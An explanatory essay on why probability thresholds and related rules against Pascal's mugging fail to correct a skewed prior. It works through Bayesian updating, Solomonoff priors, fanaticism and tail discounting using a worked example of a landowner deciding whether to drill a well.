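# Why probability thresholds fail when the prior itself is skewed

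## Priors, expected utility and rules for small probabilities

Decision theory studies how people should choose when they do not know what their choices will lead to. On the standard account, a person assigns probabilities to the ways the world might be, revises them as evidence comes in, and picks the action whose outcomes are best on average, weighted by probability. This works well for everyday decisions, such as whether to carry an umbrella or buy insurance, but badly when someone describes an outcome so enormous that even a minute chance of it outweighs everything else. Mathematicians and philosophers have proposed rules to prevent this since the eighteenth century. The starting probabilities may also be wrong, so that a poorly supported idea begins with a large share of the total. Whether the rules for minute chances help with this second problem depends on which part of the calculation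 they alter.

### Hypotheses and evidence

A hypothesis is an account of how the world works that is complete enough to predict the result of each available action. The prior is the set of probabilities a person gives to rival hypotheses before considering a piece of evidence, and the posterior is the set of probabilities afterwards. The prior is updated to the posterior using the likelihood, which is how probable the evidence would be if a given hypothesis were true. An absurd hypothesis can have a high likelihood, because it only has to predict the evidence.

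Bayes' rule, which turns a prior into a posterior, is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, and the rule is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) works through a case with real mortality figures. Pick at random an American who was alive on January 1, 2000. The chance that this person died during the year was about 0.87%, which makes the prior odds about 0.0088. Now add that the person was at least 75. About 57% of those who died that year were that old, against 5.6% of those who survived, so the likelihood ratio is about 10. Multiplying gives odds of 0.089, or a probability of 8.2%.

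Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the strength of the evidence, so if the prior odds on a hypothesis are a thousand times too high, the posterior odds are too. Contrary evidence can still push the hypothesis's probability close to zero, but it has to be a thousand times stronger than it would with the right prior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people can often agree on how well a hypothesis predicts the data while disagreeing about how probable it was to begin with.

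So where should a prior come from? One well-known proposal turns Occam's razor into a formula. Write each hypothesis as a computer program, count the program's length in bits, and halve the weight for every bit. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) gives the standard version, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in the 1960s:

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−ℓ(p)) over every program p whose output begins with x

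Here x is the string of observations so far and ℓ(p) is the length of program p. The predicted probability of the next observation is M for x with that observation appended, divided by M for x alone. Short programs dominate the sum, so simple explanations get most of the weight.

The formula depends on an arbitrary choice of universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. A program that is short on one such machine may be long on another. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) objects that different machines therefore yield different priors and different predictions. Its other main objection is that nobody can compute the prior exactly, although computable approximations exist. Defenders reply to the first objection that the priors converge as data accumulate, but this is little help to someone who has to decide before much data has arrived.

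In ordinary life, a complexity penalty is milder than it sounds. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, gives the arithmetic in *Pascal's Muggle*. A hypothesis that takes 20 bits to specify has a prior of 2⁻²⁰, or one in 1,048,576. To bring it to roughly even odds, a person needs evidence that is 1,048,576 times more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Anyone can get evidence that strong by flipping a coin 20 times and writing down the exact sequence of heads and tails. That sequence had about one chance in a million beforehand, but a person who has just recorded it can reasonably believe it occurred.

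### Expected utility

Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is. The expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability given that action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying it is a mild nuisance and has a utility of 5 in any weather. Leaving it at home has a utility of 10 if the day is dry and 0 if it rains. With a 0.6 chance of rain, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so taking it is the better choice.

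If the chance of rain falls to 0.4, leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 6 and becomes the better choice. At exactly 0.5, the two actions tie. The utilities matter too. In a second version of the example, the outcomes keep their order, but getting soaked has a utility of 2, carrying the umbrella 4 and a dry walk without it 8. With the chance of rain back at 0.6, leaving the umbrella is now better, by 4.4 to 4. Every term in the sum is a probability times a utility, so a large enough change in either can reverse the choice.

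### Pascal's mugging

In late 2007 Yudkowsky coined the name "Pascal's mugging" for a case in which the utility factor becomes so large that it dominates the expected-utility calculation. In the version in *Pascal's Muggle*, a poorly dressed stranger asks for five dollars. The stranger claims to be a "Matrix Lord" who runs this world as a simulation from a universe with vast computing power, and offers to save 3↑↑↑↑3 people living in other simulations in return for the money. In the 2007 version the stranger threatens to kill them instead, but the calculation is the same. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. One arrow is exponentiation, so 3↑5 is 243. Two arrows repeat the exponentiation, so 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, which is 7,625,597,484,987. With three arrows, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents more than seven trillion layers high, and the stranger's number, with four arrows, is far larger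 still.

The stranger is almost certainly lying. An expected-utility maximiser can agree with that and still has to ask how close to certain "almost" is. For moderately absurd promises the complexity penalty gives a good answer. Suppose the offer is a googol of lives, 10¹⁰⁰. To state the hypothesis in full one would have to write out the laws of the higher universe and the stranger's state of mind, and if that takes more than about 332 bits, the prior falls below one in a googol and the expected gain falls below one life. The trouble starts when the promise grows:

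| Lives promised | Program length at which the expected gain is one life |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | about 60 bits |
| 10⁸⁰, roughly the number of atoms within range of telescopes | about 266 bits |
| 10¹⁰⁰, a googol | about 332 bits |
| 10 to the power of a googol, a googolplex | about 3.3 × 10¹⁰⁰ bits |

The last hypothesis takes far fewer bits than that to state, because a googolplex is two exponentiations and a very short program can specify it. Short programs can also specify the numbers written in up-arrow notation. Each added bit halves the probability, but a few added bits can turn a large number into a tower of exponents, so the product of the probability and the number grows without limit.

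The problem therefore extends beyond a single stranger's claim. If a hypothesis involving 3↑↑4 people outweighs all everyday considerations, a slightly longer one involving 3↑↑5 people outweighs that, and so on. Peter de Blanc proved a theorem based on this point in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007). It concerns an agent that faces an unknown function from numbers to numbers and gives positive probability to every computable function that fits the data so far. Those probabilities may shrink quickly down the list of programs, but some positive computable function must bound them from below.

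The proof considers the largest output that any of the first n programs produces on a given untested input. As n rises, this maximum exceeds every computable function infinitely often, including the one that limits how fast the prior can shrink. So infinitely many hypotheses have a utility whose absolute size is at least one divided by their probability. Each contributes a term of size 1 or more to the expected-utility sum, and the sum therefore does not converge. It follows that a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded. Evidence does not solve the problem, because these hypotheses agree with everything the agent has already observed and produce extreme values only on inputs it has not yet tried.

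*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009), a sequel, extends the result to an agent that repeatedly acts and observes. De Blanc writes that the agent could avoid the result by considering fewer hypotheses, using an uncomputable utility function, or basing its utility on something other than its own perceptions. He suggests that bounding the utility function may be the simplest option.

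The same prior causes no such trouble for prediction because no hypothesis can give an observation a probability above 1, as *Pascal's Muggle* explains. Longer programs therefore add less and less to a forecast, and the sum converges quickly. Utility has no such limit unless we impose one.

The version best known to philosophers is milder. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009) is a dialogue in which a mugger who has forgotten his gun tries to talk Blaise Pascal out of his wallet. The mugger first promises to return with double the value of the contents, then ten times, then two thousand times. Pascal sensibly replies that the bigger the promised sum, the less likely he is to see it. The mugger then claims to be a magical "Operator of the Seventh Dimension" and asks how probable it is that he has such powers and will keep any promise he makes tonight, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10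 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶). The wallet is worth one happy day to him, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days (10¹⁸) for it. Pascal can therefore expect 100 happy days in exchange for one, so he hands over the wallet.

This story involves no complexity prior. Pascal's mistake, if he makes one, is committing to a single probability before he hears the size of the promise. Had he continued to reason as he did about the money, he could have kept the wallet. Yudkowsky objects to Bostrom's numbers on much the same ground, since 10¹⁸ is small enough for a complexity penalty to offset, and he would readily put the chance of meeting a Matrix Lord below one in 10¹⁸. His own version is harder because the probability does fall as the promise grows, but it cannot fall fast enough to compensate.

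### Fanaticism and three rules against it

Fanaticism is the view that any chance of a prize, however small, is better than a sure good if the prize is large enough. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) defines it precisely as the claim that, for any probability ε above zero and any finite value v, there is some finite value V such that a gamble paying V with probability ε, and nothing otherwise, is better than v for certain. Anyone who maximises expected value and thinks value has no upper limit must accept this. Maximising expected *utility* doesn't by itself require it, because utility can be any increasing function of value, including one that flattens out, so that each further million lives adds less than the million before.

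In *Tiny probabilities of great value*, Petra Kosonen shows how ordinary-looking steps can lead to accepting tiny chances of huge payoffs. Charity A saves one life for certain. Charity B has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 lives, which is ten in expectation, and many people would choose it. Charity Z has a probability of 10⁻²⁶ of saving 10²⁷ lives, which is also ten in expectation, but almost nobody would choose it. A second case makes it harder to say where to stop. A devil offers someone with a year to live a trade that gives ten happy years with probability 0.999 and immediate death otherwise. The next trade raises this to a hundred years but lowers the probability to 0.999², and the offers continue in the same way. Each trade looks favorable, but after 50,000 of them the person has less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of an unimaginably long life.

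Philosophers disagree about how to respond to this. Wilkinson accepts fanaticism, arguing that rejecting it has stranger consequences, such as making the ranking of two options today depend on what happened in ancient Egypt. Kosonen calls the debate inconclusive because several principles that support fanaticism contradict one another, and some fanatical agents will pay to keep things they could have kept for free. Both sides take the probability as given in the description of the case and disagree about how to act on it.

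Most of the best-known remedies are also old. Wilkinson traces the idea of ignoring small probabilities to the eighteenth-century mathematicians d'Alembert and Buffon, and cites the economist Kenneth Arrow as an advocate of bounded utility. The leverage penalty is more recent. The Charity Z example can illustrate how each remedy affects the product of probability and utility.

A probability threshold is a cut-off below which a decision-maker treats a probability as zero. With the cut-off at one in a million, Charity Z's probability of 10⁻²⁶ becomes 0, and so does the product.

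Bounded utility sets a finite maximum and minimum on the utility an outcome can have. If the best possible outcome counts for no more than a million lives, Charity Z is worth at most 10⁻²⁶ × 10⁶, or 10⁻²⁰ of a life.

A leverage penalty divides a hypothesis's prior probability by the number of people one agent could affect if the hypothesis were true. Yudkowsky credits the reasoning behind it to the economist Robin Hanson. Suppose a charity promises to save 10²⁷ lives, and the probability that it can do so was 10⁻²⁶ before the penalty. Dividing that probability by 10²⁷ and then multiplying by 10²⁷ lives leaves an expected gain of 10⁻²⁶ of a life. Promising more lives doesn't raise the expected gain, because the penalty grows in proportion.

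All three rules work as their designers intended when a tiny probability is attached to a huge stake. The case of a landowner deciding whether to drill a well tests how they handle a probability that is wrongly large. The landowner's prior gives a poorly supported account of what is underground far more weight than the available reasons justify. The stakes are ordinary, and the probability that drives the decision is far from tiny.

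## What makes a prior skewed toward a bad hypothesis

### The well

A landowner is deciding whether to drill a well. Not drilling has a utility of 0, and a working well has a utility of 1. The bad hypothesis, B, is that pressurized salt water lies beneath the aquifer, that the clay holding it down is thin at this spot, and that drilling would open a leak nobody could plug. If B is true, drilling ruins the aquifer, which has a utility of -1,000.

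The landowner has survey records of wells sunk through the same kind of rock. They support a probability of about one in a million (10⁻⁶) for B, but the landowner assigns it a prior of 0.05. The records are part of the background to this prior, so "evidence" from here on means the results of any further tests.

Let p be the weight on B, g the gain from a good well and L the loss from a ruined aquifer. The expected utility of drilling is (1 − p)g − pL. Setting this equal to 0, the utility of leaving the ground alone, gives the break-even weight:

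p = g / (g + L) = 1/1001

That is slightly less than 0.1%. Above it the landowner should leave the ground alone, and below it the landowner should drill.

| Weight on B | Expected utility of drilling | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ (the records) | about +0.999 | drill |
| 1/1001 (break-even) | 0 | either |
| 0.05 (the skewed prior) | −49.05 | don't drill |

A landowner with the skewed prior is 95% confident that B is false and still refuses to drill. The prior is 50,000 times higher than the records support, but the size of the error matters less than whether the prior is above or below 1/1001. Someone who gave B a probability of 10⁻⁴ would be overestimating it a hundredfold and would still drill, with an expected utility of about 0.90.

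### By what standard is 0.05 too high?

Frequencies give the clearest way to tell whether a prior is skewed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes the Principal Principle, a norm that your degree of belief in an event should equal the chance you suppose it has, unless you have better information about it. If one comparable well in a million has ruined its aquifer, the landowner should start at about 10⁻⁶. Which wells are comparable is debatable, but to keep 0.05, the landowner needs a reason to treat this site as unlike the recorded ones.

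Many hypotheses have no such record. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* makes this point about a mugger who promises a billion dollars tomorrow in exchange for a wallet today. People who give the promise a probability of one in a billion do so because they can imagine some scenarios in which the mugger is telling the truth and many more in which he isn't, not because they have a model in which one mugger in a billion is honest.

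When there are no frequencies to go on, objective Bayesians hold that the evidence should fix the prior, or at least constrain it. Their best-known rule is the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities that the evidence supports equally. But the result depends on how one divides up the possibilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of a square whose side is between 1 and 4 centimetres. Equal weight for each centimetre of length gives a probability of 1/3 that the side is under 2 centimetres, while equal weight for each square centimetre of area gives 3/15. Some defenders reply that the two judgements of equal support contradict each other, so at least one must be mistaken and the principle is not to blame. That may be right, but it doesn't tell the landowner which division to use. Splitting the possibilities into "drilling ruins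 the aquifer" and "it doesn't" would give B a weight of one half, which is even worse than 0.05.

Subjective Bayesians reject the question of what makes a prior skewed. They hold that any prior is permissible if it is coherent, which mainly means that its numbers obey the laws of probability. A prior that gives 0.05 to B and 0.95 to its negation is therefore permissible. Critics usually object that this standard permits almost anything, including a prior that would prevent someone from ever generalising, however much data they had.

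Subjectivists can answer that complaint with theorems about merging opinions, which show that, under certain conditions, two people who share a growing body of evidence must each be certain that their probabilities will eventually converge. As with simplicity priors, the convergence may come too late for the landowner's decision. Subjectivists can also compare Bayesianism to deductive logic, which people use to work out what follows from whatever premises they choose. I find this defence of the landowner self-defeating, because people often criticise one another's premises, and the 0.05 is a premise.

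Agreement among reasonable priors is a weaker standard that even a subjectivist can use. Suppose that well-informed people who have read the records give B weights ranging from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴. They disagree by up to a factor of ten thousand, but all of them would drill. The landowner's prior of 0.05 lies far outside that range and reverses the decision. Agreement proves nothing by itself, since a whole profession can share a mistake, but we can apply this standard without identifying the one correct prior, as long as every weight the grounds could reasonably support falls on one side of break-even and the landowner's falls on the other.

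### Cases that resemble skew

In a Pascal's mugging, everyone agrees that the probability is tiny. The well example becomes such a case if B's probability stays at 10⁻⁶ and the loss rises to 10 million. Drilling then has an expected utility of about −9, and the landowner refuses because the stake is so large. Someone who dislikes that result objects to expected utility or to the utility scale. In the original case the loss is only 1,000, which would not stop anyone from drilling if B had the probability the records support.

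A high weight can also be correct. If one in twenty wells in the district had let in salt water, 0.05 would be the right prior and the landowner would be right not to drill. Nor does a reassuring report always justify a tiny probability. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability is only as good as the argument behind it. With X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound,

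P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is one chance in a thousand that the report's argument is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it is, the overall chance is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flawed argument is realistic. One estimate is that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would face retraction if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and hospital studies imply dosing errors in about 1–2% of cases.

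This is the best argument for distrusting the landowner's 10⁻⁶, but it doesn't bring the probability of B anywhere near 0.05. Putting the same two figures into the formula roughly doubles the weight on B, to two in a million. To reach 0.05, the landowner would need something like a 10% chance that the records are worthless and even odds on B if they are. Doubts about the records are a good reason for the 10%, but they give no reason for the even odds.

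The landowner's list of hypotheses may also leave out the truth. Scientists often knowingly work with lists like this. *New Semantics for Bayesian Inference* (2018) gives the example of a formula relating a tropical storm's minimum pressure to its maximum wind speed. The formula rests on physically impossible idealisations, so every version of it is false, yet statisticians still assign probabilities to the versions. The paper suggests reading each probability as the chance that a version is closer to the truth than the others on the list. If the real danger at the well is a sinkhole, and the landowner has considered only salt water and an uneventful well, moving weight between those two won't help. The landowner needs to add the sinkhole to the list. This differs from a skewed prior, where the right hypothesis is already on the list but has too little weight.

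### Where the extra weight comes from

The language in which a simplicity prior measures simplicity can skew it. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* contrasts a "natural" universal machine, on which a string of zeros is simpler than a string of zeros followed by ones, with a "gruesome" machine, on which the second string is simpler. Someone who has seen only zeros will expect another zero with the natural machine and may expect a one with the gruesome machine. B has the same form as the zeros followed by ones, since every recorded well was harmless and the next one is supposed to be a disaster. A weight of 10⁻⁶ corresponds to a program of about 20 bits, and a weight of 0.05 to one of about 4.3 bits. A language that shortens the description of B by 16 bits, or two characters of plain text, is therefore enough to create the whole skew.

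The differences between machines fade only as data accumulate, so *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) recommends putting existing knowledge, all of science if necessary, before the new data so that the string is always long. This helps when the existing knowledge bears on the disputed prediction. But *Solomonoff induction* (2026) cautions that the theorems relating one machine's prior to another's are much too weak to show that the two make the same predictions.

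People can skew a prior by paying attention to whatever hypothesis someone mentions. The philosopher David Thorstad calls arguments that rely on this the naming game in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025). One of his examples is the objection to Pascal's wager that one can always imagine another god, who punishes exactly the people the first god rewards. Another is a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. When many hypotheses exclude one another, their probabilities can add up to at most 1, so most of them must be very improbable.

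Suppose a neighbor mentions the salt water and the landowner gives it a probability of 0.05. Nineteen more neighbors could each describe a different disaster, and if the landowner gave each of those 0.05 too, the twenty stories would leave no probability for an ordinary well. Or suppose one neighbor claims that drilling would relieve a pressure that would otherwise destroy the aquifer, a gain of 1,000. If the landowner also gives that story 0.05, it cancels the salt water story, and drilling has an expected utility of 0.9. The landowner's choice would then depend on which neighbors happened to visit.

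### Assigning "at least 1%"

Thorstad mainly criticizes a more deliberate way of giving a hypothesis weight, which he calls the nontrivial probability gambit. A critic argues that a claim is implausible to begin with and that nobody has offered enough evidence for it. The defender doesn't directly dispute either point, but replies that the claim surely deserves some nontrivial probability, and that the stakes are high enough for that probability to settle the matter.

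The dispute is about longtermism, the view that improving the far future should be a leading priority, and in particular about the "time of perils" hypothesis. In its strong versions, the risk of a catastrophe that ends humanity's prospects is perhaps 10–20% this century, will fall by four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and will then stay low for a million years or more. If that is true, surviving this century is enormously valuable. Thorstad thinks it is far from obvious that this combination of claims deserves a probability near 1%, or even near 10⁻¹⁵.

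The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, whom Thorstad quotes, makes the case for such assignments. In *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* (2025), he argues that showing a high-stakes hypothesis to be probably false does not show that the expected stakes are low. He is right, and the well illustrates it. At a weight of 1% on B, drilling has an expected utility of −9.01, so a geologist who is 99% sure that B is false has not yet given the landowner a reason to drill. To do so, the geologist has to get the weight on B below 1/1001.

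Chappell also disagrees with Thorstad about who bears the burden of proof. In a reply to Thorstad's post, he writes that reasonable people disagree about which claims are implausible at the outset, and that neither side may treat its own prior as the default that the other must argue against. He adds that his 1% was an illustration for readers who roughly share his priors, and that Thorstad misread it as an attempt to establish a probability. In his original post, he accepts that a vanishingly low probability is sometimes warranted, and he dismisses Pascal's muggers on that basis.

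Restating a probability as the answer to a different question is a useful check on a prior, as long as someone does the calculation. A commenter on Chappell's post tried to use this check to show that the person whose number sounds more modest can be the overconfident one. Giving the time of perils a probability of 10% sounds modest next to giving it 10⁻²⁰, but it seemed to commit a person to absurdly small chances of extinction in particular distant centuries. The commenter later withdrew the argument after working out that the expected future remains enormous even if the risk falls only in proportion to 1/N by the Nth century.

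Chappell's arithmetic and Thorstad's demand for grounds are compatible. A 1% chance of disaster would settle whether to drill the well, so the landowner needs grounds for the 1%. Thorstad's counting argument is stronger against detailed stories than broad ones, since "drilling goes badly wrong somehow" covers many possibilities and may deserve far more weight than B.

He also observes that each repetition of the gambit lowers B's probability. B requires salt water, thin clay and a leak that nobody can plug. If the landowner generously allows 1% for the salt water, 1% for thin clay given the salt water, and 1% for an unpluggable leak given both, B gets one in a million, the same weight that the records support. Even two such factors would give 10⁻⁴, which is below break-even. The landowner reaches 1% or more only by assigning it to the whole story at once.

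### When evidence can repair the prior

One bit of evidence against B is a result that is twice as probable if B is false as if it is true, so each bit halves the odds on B. The skewed prior puts those odds at 1 to 19, and break-even is at 1 to 1,000. The landowner therefore needs evidence that favors "not B" by a factor of about 53, or 5.7 bits, before drilling is worthwhile. To lower the probability of B to the 10⁻⁶ that the records supported, the landowner needs a factor of about 52,600, or 15.7 bits.

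Suppose a seismic test comes back clear ten times as often when B is false as when it is true, and that repeated tests are independent once we know whether B is true.

| Clear tests | Odds on B | Expected utility of drilling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 19 | −49.05 |
| 1 | 1 to 190 | −4.24 |
| 2 | 1 to 1,900 | +0.47 |
| 5 | 1 to 1,900,000 | above +0.999 |

Two clear tests change the decision, and five are more than enough to offset the skew. Offsetting it takes a lot of evidence by the standards of ordinary research. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) reproduces a widely used scale on which a factor above 150 counts as very strong evidence. A factor of 150 is about 7.2 bits, which is enough for the landowner to drill but less than half the amount needed to offset the skew.

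All of this assumes that B and its rivals predict different test results. Suppose instead that no instrument can detect the weakness in the clay, so B predicts the same observations as the ordinary-well hypothesis until the drill goes through. Every test result is then equally probable under both hypotheses, so each test has a likelihood ratio of 1 and supplies zero bits of evidence. The odds stay at 1 to 19 even after a thousand clear tests.

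Statisticians have a general account of this situation. Divide the unknown facts into θ₁, which the data y depend on directly, and θ₂, which makes no difference to the data once θ₁ is fixed. In symbols, p(y | θ₁, θ₂) = p(y | θ₁). It follows that

p(θ₂ | θ₁, y) = p(θ₂ | θ₁)

Once θ₁ is known, the data add nothing to what the prior implied about θ₂. *The Bayesian Way* credits this definition of a non-identifiable quantity to the statistician Philip Dawid, and notes that we can still learn something about θ₂ indirectly. Suppose θ₁ is the thickness of the clay and θ₂ is whether it will give way. If the landowner believes that thin clay gives way more often, measuring the thickness will change the weight on B. But that belief is also part of the prior. The posterior weight on B is an average of the weights the prior gave it at each thickness, so if the prior gave B at least 0.05 at every thickness,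 no measurement can bring it below 0.05.

Gustafson (2020), in *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification*, shows that with unlimited data, the odds between two hypotheses settle at the prior odds multiplied by a ratio. This is the ratio of the prior probability densities, under each hypothesis, of the observable facts that turned out to be true. If both hypotheses spread their density over the observable facts in the same way, the ratio is always 1 and no amount of data can move the odds.

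Gustafson's example is an HIV survey of 787 people, with 699 negative results, 52 positive and 36 missing. Without an assumption about why results are missing, we can't infer from the survey what share of the missing ones would have been positive, and a larger survey with the same gap wouldn't help. Nobody can use these data to test the common assumption that results go missing at random. Yet in Gustafson's calculation, its odds against the alternative rise by a factor of 3.73, because his two priors gave different densities to the proportion of missing results. An untestable hypothesis can therefore gain or lose weight as data come in because of how someone set up the priors.

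The weight on the undetectable version of B can't move even that much, because this version agrees with the ordinary hypothesis about everything observable before drilling. Checks for conflict between a prior and the data therefore can't reveal a problem. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove a theorem about an agent whose prior favors a hypothesis of this kind. The landowner can still use the records to argue about the weight on B, by asking how often hidden flaws have turned up at similar sites. But only drilling could settle the question, and a landowner who gives B a weight of 0.05 won't drill.

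## Ignoring probabilities below a threshold

People often ignore remote dangers, and some philosophers have proposed a rule that they should do so when the probability is low enough. This rule doesn't allow the landowner to ignore the story about salt water. Nobody has good reason to believe the story, but it is fairly probable under the landowner's prior.

### Versions of the rule

In what is now called the St. Petersburg game, a player flips a fair coin until it lands on heads and wins 2ⁿ dollars if that takes n flips. Each possible number of flips adds $1 to the expected winnings (½ × $2 for one flip, ¼ × $4 for two, and so on), so the expected winnings are infinite. Yet half of all games pay only $2, and few people would pay much to play. In a 1714 letter, the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed solving this puzzle by ignoring cases with a very small probability, which he said "must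 be neglected and counted for nulls" (quoted in Kosonen 2022, *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*).

In the simplest modern version, the chooser sets a threshold t, deletes every outcome whose probability is below t, scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add to 1, and then maximizes expected utility as usual. A similar version deletes states instead of outcomes, where a state is a way the world might be that the chooser can't control, such as B being true. Among recent defenders, Bradley Monton holds that rational people must discount small probabilities in some way like this, while N. J. J. Smith holds only that they may.

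Smith argues, in Rethink Priorities' summary, that every practical activity tolerates some error. A builder who needs a board 10.5 cm wide can use one that is 2 mm off, and a more exact board would not improve the building. Smith concludes that for any gamble in any decision, there is some probability ε above zero below which a rational person need not consider outcomes.

Proposed thresholds vary enormously. According to Kosonen, Buffon put the threshold at 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, which reasonable people disregard. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between a 47-year-old man's chance of dying within a day and a 37-year-old's. Monton treats the chance of 50 tails in a row as negligible, which puts the threshold at about 1 in 2 quadrillion. The landowner's 0.05 is 500 times the highest of these figures.

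A rule that ignores each outcome with a probability below a threshold t can end up ignoring every outcome. *How to discount small probabilities* (Pruss, 2022) illustrates this with a lottery in which a machine picks a whole number at random between −1 and some huge N and pays that many dollars. The game is clearly worth playing, but every number has a probability below t, so the rule ignores them all. Pruss instead ranks the outcomes from worst to best, marks off a small amount of probability at each end, and gives the outcomes beyond each cutoff the value at that cutoff. A variant removes the marked-off probability altogether and rescales the rest. Philosophers call this family of rules tail discounting.

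### The well with a threshold of 1 in 10,000

At Buffon's threshold of t = 10⁻⁴, the landowner keeps B in the calculation because its probability is 0.05. Drilling therefore still has an expected utility of −49.05.

Tail discounting makes almost no difference. The worst 10⁻⁴ of the probability belongs entirely to B, and the best 10⁻⁴ belongs entirely to the good well. If the landowner removes both and rescales, B still has 0.0499 of the remaining 0.9998, and drilling has an expected utility of −48.96. Pruss's version changes nothing, because the value at each cut is the same as the value beyond it.

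To ignore B, the landowner would need a threshold above 0.05. Pruss assumes that any sensible threshold is below 1 in 100, and the well example illustrates why. In a district where salt water ruins one well in a hundred, landowners with a threshold of 0.06 would all ignore the danger. A hundred of them would gain 99 working wells and lose one aquifer, for a total of 99 − 1,000 = −901. They would also ignore the danger in a district where salt water ruins one well in twenty.

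Here the rule doesn't help even a landowner with the right prior. When B has a weight of 10⁻⁶, deleting it raises the expected utility of drilling from about 0.999 to 1, and the landowner drills either way. Deletion changes a choice only when the weight on B lies between the break-even weight and t. With a gain of 1 and t = 10⁻⁴, the break-even weight is below t only if the loss is greater than 9,999. The table gives the original well and two others with larger losses.

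| Weight on B | Loss if B is true | Expected utility of drilling, no threshold | After deleting probabilities below 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1,000 | −49.05 | −49.05 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 | about +0.999 | +1 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10 million | about −9 | +1 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 | about −4 | +1 |

The third row is the Pascal's mugging version of the well, and there the rule does its job. The last row is more worrying.

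### When the prior hides a real danger

A prior can also give a danger too little weight. Suppose that salt water ruins one well in a hundred in this district and that the aquifer supplies a whole town, so the loss is 100,000. The landowner, who badly wants a well, gives the danger a weight of only 5 × 10⁻⁵, which is 200 times too low. Without a threshold, the landowner still refuses to drill, because even this weight multiplied by 100,000 gives an expected loss of 5 against a gain of 1. With a threshold of 10⁻⁴, the landowner ignores the danger and drills. At the correct weight of 1%, drilling has an expected utility of about −999.

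High stakes normally leave a margin for error in the prior. The landowner could underestimate this danger by a factor of nearly a thousand and still make the right choice, since the break-even weight is 1 in 100,001. The threshold removes most of that margin. It does not correct an overestimate like the skewed prior's 0.05, and it makes some underestimates more dangerous, so it isn't a general safeguard against bad priors.

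Small risks also add up across people. Kosonen describes someone firing into the air at a crowded celebration. Everyone enjoys a few seconds of excitement, and each person's chance of being hit is negligible, but the bullet will probably hit someone. If we ignore each person's risk separately, the shot counts as better for everybody, which is absurd. Similarly, 20,000 landowners who each ignore an independent 5 × 10⁻⁵ risk of ruining an aquifer will together ruin one on average.

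Defenders can reply that people should apply the threshold to the whole group of choices. Pruss similarly suggests that a person who repeatedly faces the same small chance should trim the outcomes of a policy instead of those of each decision. This works when the risks are independent. But if B is a claim about the whole rock formation, so that either every well leaks or none does, grouping the wells doesn't change B's probability.

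### Deleting before or after the evidence

A landowner could delete improbable hypotheses from the prior before any tests, or keep them and delete only when choosing. The two practices can give different results once evidence arrives, because no evidence can bring back a hypothesis deleted from the prior. Its odds are zero, and Bayes' rule updates odds by multiplying them.

Suppose B starts at a probability of 10⁻⁶, as the records support, and four independent tests each give a warning that is ten times as likely if B is true as if it is false. A landowner who kept track of B's probability now puts it at about 1%, which is far above the threshold, and drilling has an expected utility of about −8.9. A landowner who discarded B at the start, or after each test, drills despite the four warnings.

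Most defenders intend the more cautious practice. Rethink Priorities calls it foolish to judge improbable outcomes impossible, and describes rounding down as replacing the real gamble with a simplified one for a particular decision. Barrington (2022), a critic, likewise supposes in *Deontological decision theory* that people who discount small probabilities will rescale the remaining ones.

Waiting until the moment of choice prevents a serious mistake, but it doesn't help with the skewed prior. If B starts at 0.05 and tests with a factor of ten keep coming back clear, its weight falls below 10⁻⁴ after the third test. The landowner had good reason to drill after the second. And if B is the undetectable version, no test lowers its weight, so the landowner could never delete it.

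### Splitting a hypothesis into pieces

Splitting B into narrower hypotheses can make the simple threshold delete it. If the clay is divided into 1,000 small patches, B can be split into 1,000 versions, each with the leak starting in a different patch. Spreading the 0.05 evenly gives each version a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁵. All of them fall below the threshold, so the landowner ignores them and drills.

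But the same trick can remove any danger. In a district where one well in twenty leaks, dividing the places where a leak could start into 1,000 patches is enough to put the probability for each patch below the threshold, so the leak is ignored. Rethink Priorities mentions a driver who has a 1 in 100,000 chance of crashing on the way to the shop. The chance of crashing in any given inch is far smaller, so a driver who considered each inch separately would see no reason to wear a seatbelt.

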